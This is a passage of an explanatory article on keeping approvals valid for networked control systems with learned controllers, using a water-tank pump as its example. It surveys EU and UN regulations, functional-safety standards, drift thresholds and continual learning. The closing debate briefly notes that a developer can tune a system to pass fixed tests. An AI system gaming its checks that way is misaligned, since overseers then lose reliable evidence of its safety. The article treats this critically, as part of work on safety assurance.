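Keeping the tank permanently disconnected would remove most of these routes, but it would also remove some protection. After a pump failure, a tank at 550 cubic metres can fall below 200 in under three hours. If the system can send an alarm off site, an engineer can be on the way within minutes; otherwise, the first sign of trouble may be a call from a customer with no water. Isolation also delays security updates and prevents remote experts from helping in an emergency.

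At some sites, incoming data matters for safety too. A dam operator who lowers a reservoir before a storm needs a rainfall forecast, and losing it could increase the risk of a flood. The tank's safety does not depend on its forecast, because the monitor already allows for the highest and lowest demand at every hour.

An isolated site still takes in outside data, because engineers bring in laptops, memory sticks and replacement parts. Its owner may also be slower to notice an intruder, since nobody outside receives its logs.

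For a single tank, the outward diode is therefore the easiest connection to justify, followed by vendor access that staff switch on when they need it. The live feed is harder to justify because an operator could look up tomorrow's highest temperature on an office computer and type it into the controller in perhaps a minute a day. A clock also provides most of the saving on electricity, and the remaining 2,800 euros a year might not even pay for maintaining the exchange computer and the checking device.

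A company with 50 such tanks could use one exchange computer for all of them and gain up to 140,000 euros a year. But one false file could then make 50 pumps start in the same hour. The monitors would keep every tank in range, but the company would still need to stagger the pumps to protect the electricity grid.

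## What standards and laws require before and after connection

Suppose an inspector approves the tank's installation on 1 March. By the next winter, the weather service may have replaced its forecasting model, the vendor may have updated the controller, a new housing estate may have raised demand, and attackers may have found a flaw in the exchange computer. Several of the facts behind the approval would then have changed, even though the approval itself had not. The Taum Sauk reservoir failed after changes were made to its instruments and control program during service.

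Laws require evidence before a system is used and again after certain changes. Most define these as changes to the product, so a change in the outside data may not count.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most equipment with powered moving parts, which would normally include an electric pump and its controls. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, and an older directive applies until then. Some copies of the regulation still show the uncorrected date, 14 January.

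Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, compile a technical file and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the file must also describe the system's capabilities, limitations, data and testing. National authorities can request the file for at least ten years. Many machines need no outside check before sale. But an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers a trained network that no longer changes. This uncertainty probably does not affect the tank's learned controller, because the fixed monitor performs the safety function.

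The rules on corruption require that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also record any intervention in its software or settings, legitimate or not. For the tank, these rules would cover the value 920 in the monitor's formula.

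A slipped sensor is different because its false reading reaches the controller uncorrupted. The broader rules on control systems could cover this case. They require a machine to withstand "intended and unintended external influences", including malicious attempts that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Losing or regaining a network connection must not create a hazard either. An inspector could therefore ask what the pump does when a reading is false or missing, but the regulation does not specify how large an error the pump must tolerate.

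Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" after the sale becomes legally responsible as the manufacturer and must complete a new assessment. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Rewiring a waterworks pump to bypass the monitor could qualify, but switching to another weather service probably would not.

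### UN rules for vehicles

In Europe and many other markets, each type of vehicle needs official approval before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, and No. 156, on software updates, add duties that continue afterwards. In the EU, both have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Under UN Regulation No. 155, a vehicle manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a working system for managing cyber risks. The system's certificate is valid for at most three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must then show that it has assessed the risks and dealt with them. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite navigation signals and false messages from other vehicles. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what its monitoring has found, including any new kinds of attack.

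No. 156 requires a similar certificate for managing updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, go back to the authority. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. Waymo's update after the San Francisco power cut changed the information its cars have at dark traffic signals. The United States does not apply No. 156, but under a rule like it, Waymo would have had to make this assessment before sending the update to its fleet.

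These rules cover the vehicle and its manufacturer. If another company changes how it calculates the traffic data it sends to a car, the car's software stays the same, so No. 156 probably requires nothing. The monitoring under No. 155 is meant to detect attacks rather than legitimate changes.

The newest rules cover automated driving itself. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two matching sets of requirements. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, identifies one as UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can write into their own law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

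A meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes draft rules that relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

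Monitoring of this kind is more likely to reveal a changed feed, because a manufacturer would have to report the resulting incidents whatever their cause. But it may reveal the change only after somebody has been in danger. Regulators are working on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. San Francisco's power cut showed why such a plan could be useful.

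### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their operating environment, and must resist manipulation, including by inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements address outside data more directly than the rules on corruption do, but they do not set a minimum level of resilience.

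These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as safety components in the water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation will apply without them for about 18 months.

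The tank's controller might not be a high-risk system. Under the new definition, a safety component is one that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or one that endangers them if it fails. According to the regulation's preamble, a system intended only to optimise performance has no safety function. The learned controller exists to save electricity, and the monitor keeps its mistakes from causing an overflow, so the controller's vendor can reasonably argue that it meets neither part of the definition. That argument would be much weaker without the monitor.

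If the controller did count as high-risk, its vendor would assess it, write the technical documentation and declare that it complies. The AI Act does not require an outside assessor for water supply. After the sale, the vendor would have to monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities. A "substantial modification" would require a new assessment. The waterworks, as the user, would have to make sure that input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as it controls that data. It chooses the weather service but does not control how the service calculates a forecast.

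If the vendor sells the controller before December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A new forecasting model at the weather service doesn't change the controller's design, so the controller would probably remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a controller for a town's own waterworks, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

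The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a network, though not cars, which have their own rules. Before selling such a product, the manufacturer must assess its security risks and make sure it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Afterwards, it must fix vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects the product's expected life and is normally at least five years. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting starts on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

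The Act covers online services only if the manufacturer is responsible for their software and the product needs them to perform one of its functions. It could therefore cover a controller vendor's own cloud service, but it would not cover an independent weather service.

### What the functional-safety standards add

Laws set broad aims, and engineers use technical standards to work out how to meet them. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The older functional-safety standards assume that engineers can specify what a program should do and trace each requirement into its code, which is difficult with a trained neural network.

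ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts uses of AI by the AI's role and by how well existing methods can assure it. These uses range from a learned component that makes the safety decision itself to one separate enough that it cannot affect safety. The tank's controller falls in between because it influences how often the monitor has to step in.

That influence can be large. Suppose the monitor fails to block one in every 10,000 unsafe commands. If the controller generates ten a year, one gets through about every 1,000 years. If a changed feed makes it generate one a day, one gets through about every 27 years, although neither the monitor nor the controller's software has changed.

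The technical report describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC, which published it, started work on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to set them. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI. Developers who follow it define the conditions the system must handle, show that their training and test data cover those conditions, build an argument that the system is safe, and keep checking that the argument holds after release.

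An engineer who follows these documents must ask whether the tank's test data included heatwaves and who will notice if the forecasts get worse. The engineer must still use judgement, because neither document can specify how many degrees of error are acceptable in this feed or how long a trial of a new forecasting model should last.

### Keeping the approval valid

The owner can make these judgements in advance, starting with the environment assumptions in the safety case. Each one needs an indicator that somebody can measure and a threshold at which somebody must act. Suppose the tank's monitor allows for a level reading that is wrong by up to 50 cubic metres and a pump that delivers up to 5 percent more than commanded. The owner's list could then look like this:

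| Assumption | Indicator | Investigate if | Suspend approval if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The level reading is within 50 m³ of the truth | Weekly measurement by hand | Difference exceeds 25 | Difference exceeds 50 |
| The town uses 20 to 120 m³ an hour | Outlet flow meter | Use is below 25 or above 115 | Use is below 20 or above 120 |
| The pump delivers at most 5% too much | Inlet flow meter | Excess is over 2% | Excess is over 5% |
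| The monitor rarely has to intervene | Count of blocked commands | More than 3 in a month | More than 10 in a month |

When the approval is suspended, pumping follows the fixed rule, and a person watches the tank while engineers repeat the affected part of the analysis. The first threshold in each row gives the owner time to act before the assumption fails.

The indicator also has to reveal a growing error in time. If a weekly measurement finds an error of just under 25 cubic metres, nobody will investigate, and the error will stay below 50 until the next measurement only if it grows by less than about 3.6 cubic metres a day. A sensor that drifts by 10 cubic metres an hour would pass both thresholds between two measurements, so the owner also needs the daily comparison with the flow meters.

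Deliberate changes need a similar list. A security update to the exchange computer might require only repeating the test with malformed files. For a new version of the learned controller, the vendor could replay a year of recorded data and count how often the monitor would have blocked a command. A new level sensor or any change to the monitor should require engineers to repeat the relevant proofs and test the equipment on site before it runs the pump again.

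### When the weather service replaces its model

Suppose the weather service replaces its forecasting model with a learned one. The format and units stay the same, so every file passes the checking device. The pump and controller are also unchanged. The laws above probably would not require a new assessment, so the owner's own plan has to require one.

The owner first has to find out about the change, so the contract with the weather service should require two months' notice of changes and a version number in every forecast. The exchange computer has to record that number because the file it sends to the controller leaves it out.

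The owner can then compare the new forecasts with a local thermometer for 30 days before the controller uses them. If daily errors are independent and typically 1.5 degrees, random variation in their average over the trial is typically

1.5 / √30 = 0.27 degrees.

A reasonable rule would reject the new model if its average error is more than 0.55 degrees in either direction. A model with no bias would fail this test about 5 percent of the time, and one that is consistently 1 degree too warm would fail about 95 percent of the time.

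More accurate forecasts can make the controller perform worse. Suppose the old forecasts were always 2 degrees too low, and the controller learned in training to plan for 32 degrees whenever it received 30. The new service correctly sends 32, and the controller plans for 34. The owner should therefore compare the new forecasts with the old ones as well as with thermometer readings, and replay the new forecasts through the controller before connecting the service.

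A trial in March also provides little evidence of how the model will perform in July. The owner can ask the service to run the new model on weather data from past summers that it did not train on. Rare failures are harder to test for. If thirty days of hourly files include no nonsensical ones, the 3/n rule only shows that such files make up less than about 0.4 percent of the total. That uncertainty is acceptable for the tank because its monitor never uses the forecast. The same result would be far from sufficient at a plant whose safety depended on the forecast.

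During the trial, the pump can run on a timer within the monitor's limits. If the owner also switches off the price feed, they lose about 230 euros in savings. If the new model fails, the owner can stay on the timer or find another service.

### Controllers that keep learning

A controller that retrains itself every night on the latest data is the hardest case, because a new version runs the pump each day. Test results for Monday's version are only indirect evidence about Tuesday's. Retraining also lets the feed affect the controller's future behaviour as well as its next command, so a week of false prices could cause poor decisions even after the prices are correct again. The controller can also learn from the effects of its own decisions. If the monitor always trims excessive requests, for example, the controller may never learn to avoid them, and the monitor will have to intervene more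 and more often.

A limit on each night's change can still allow a large change over time. If the controller's response to a price may change by at most 1 percent a night, it can double in 70 nights, because 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2. Each new version should therefore be compared with the one engineers originally approved, as well as with the previous night's.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to fix the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The tank's controller could therefore learn when to pump, but could not learn a new value to replace the monitor's 920. The risk assessment must also cover any hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

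Under the same regulation, a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a more specific rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change to such a system does not require a new assessment if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the documentation for the first assessment.

This protection depends on how precise the plan is. A plan worded as "The controller will adapt to local conditions" would cover almost any change. A better plan for the tank would allow only the controller's preference for particular hours to change. It would also list the data the controller may learn from, the test each version must pass, and the approved version to restore if the test fails.

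Frequent updates make that test more important. Suppose one new version in 20 is bad, and the test misses 1 percent of bad versions. With nightly updates, a bad version gets through about once every five and a half years (365 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.18 a year), compared with about once every 38 years with weekly updates. A town's water use changes slowly, so updating the tank's AI system once a week, or even once a season, would probably work almost as well.

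### Safety or paperwork

People who work on these rules disagree about how much they achieve. Siddartha Khastgir, who worked with governments and industry in this area, says in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that the new driving rules will improve safety and public trust. The international motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) also welcomes them, but calls them a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology. Both are opinions, and the rules are too new for accident figures to show how well they work.

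One dispute is whether to set fixed tests or let manufacturers argue that their own systems are safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft global regulation had no single performance threshold and relied on a safety case instead. AAMVA (2026), which represents vehicle administrators in North America, supported performance-based requirements rather than detailed prescriptions. A fixed test is easy to check, but it covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a developer can tune a system to pass it. A safety case can address a new kind of data feed, but the company seeking approval writes it.

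The worry about paperwork has a strong precedent in the RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A smaller example is the 2023 failure of the UK flight-planning system, which stopped on a case that its written design covered but its software did not.

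There is also evidence that outside checks prevent harm. In 2012, David Levine and colleagues compared Californian workplaces randomly chosen for safety inspections with similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces. The result may not carry over to software, but it suggests that checks work better when somebody compares the documents with the site.

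Incident reports could turn into paperwork in the same way. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal for the new driving rules' guidance says that manufacturers analyse every occurrence but need not find a corrective action each time. This is reasonable because some incidents are not the car's fault, but it also means a manufacturer could analyse a hundred incidents caused by the same bad feed and change nothing. A regulator could check for this by asking the company which assumptions have crossed their thresholds in the past year and what it did each time. If none has, the thresholds may be too loose, or nobody may be measuring.
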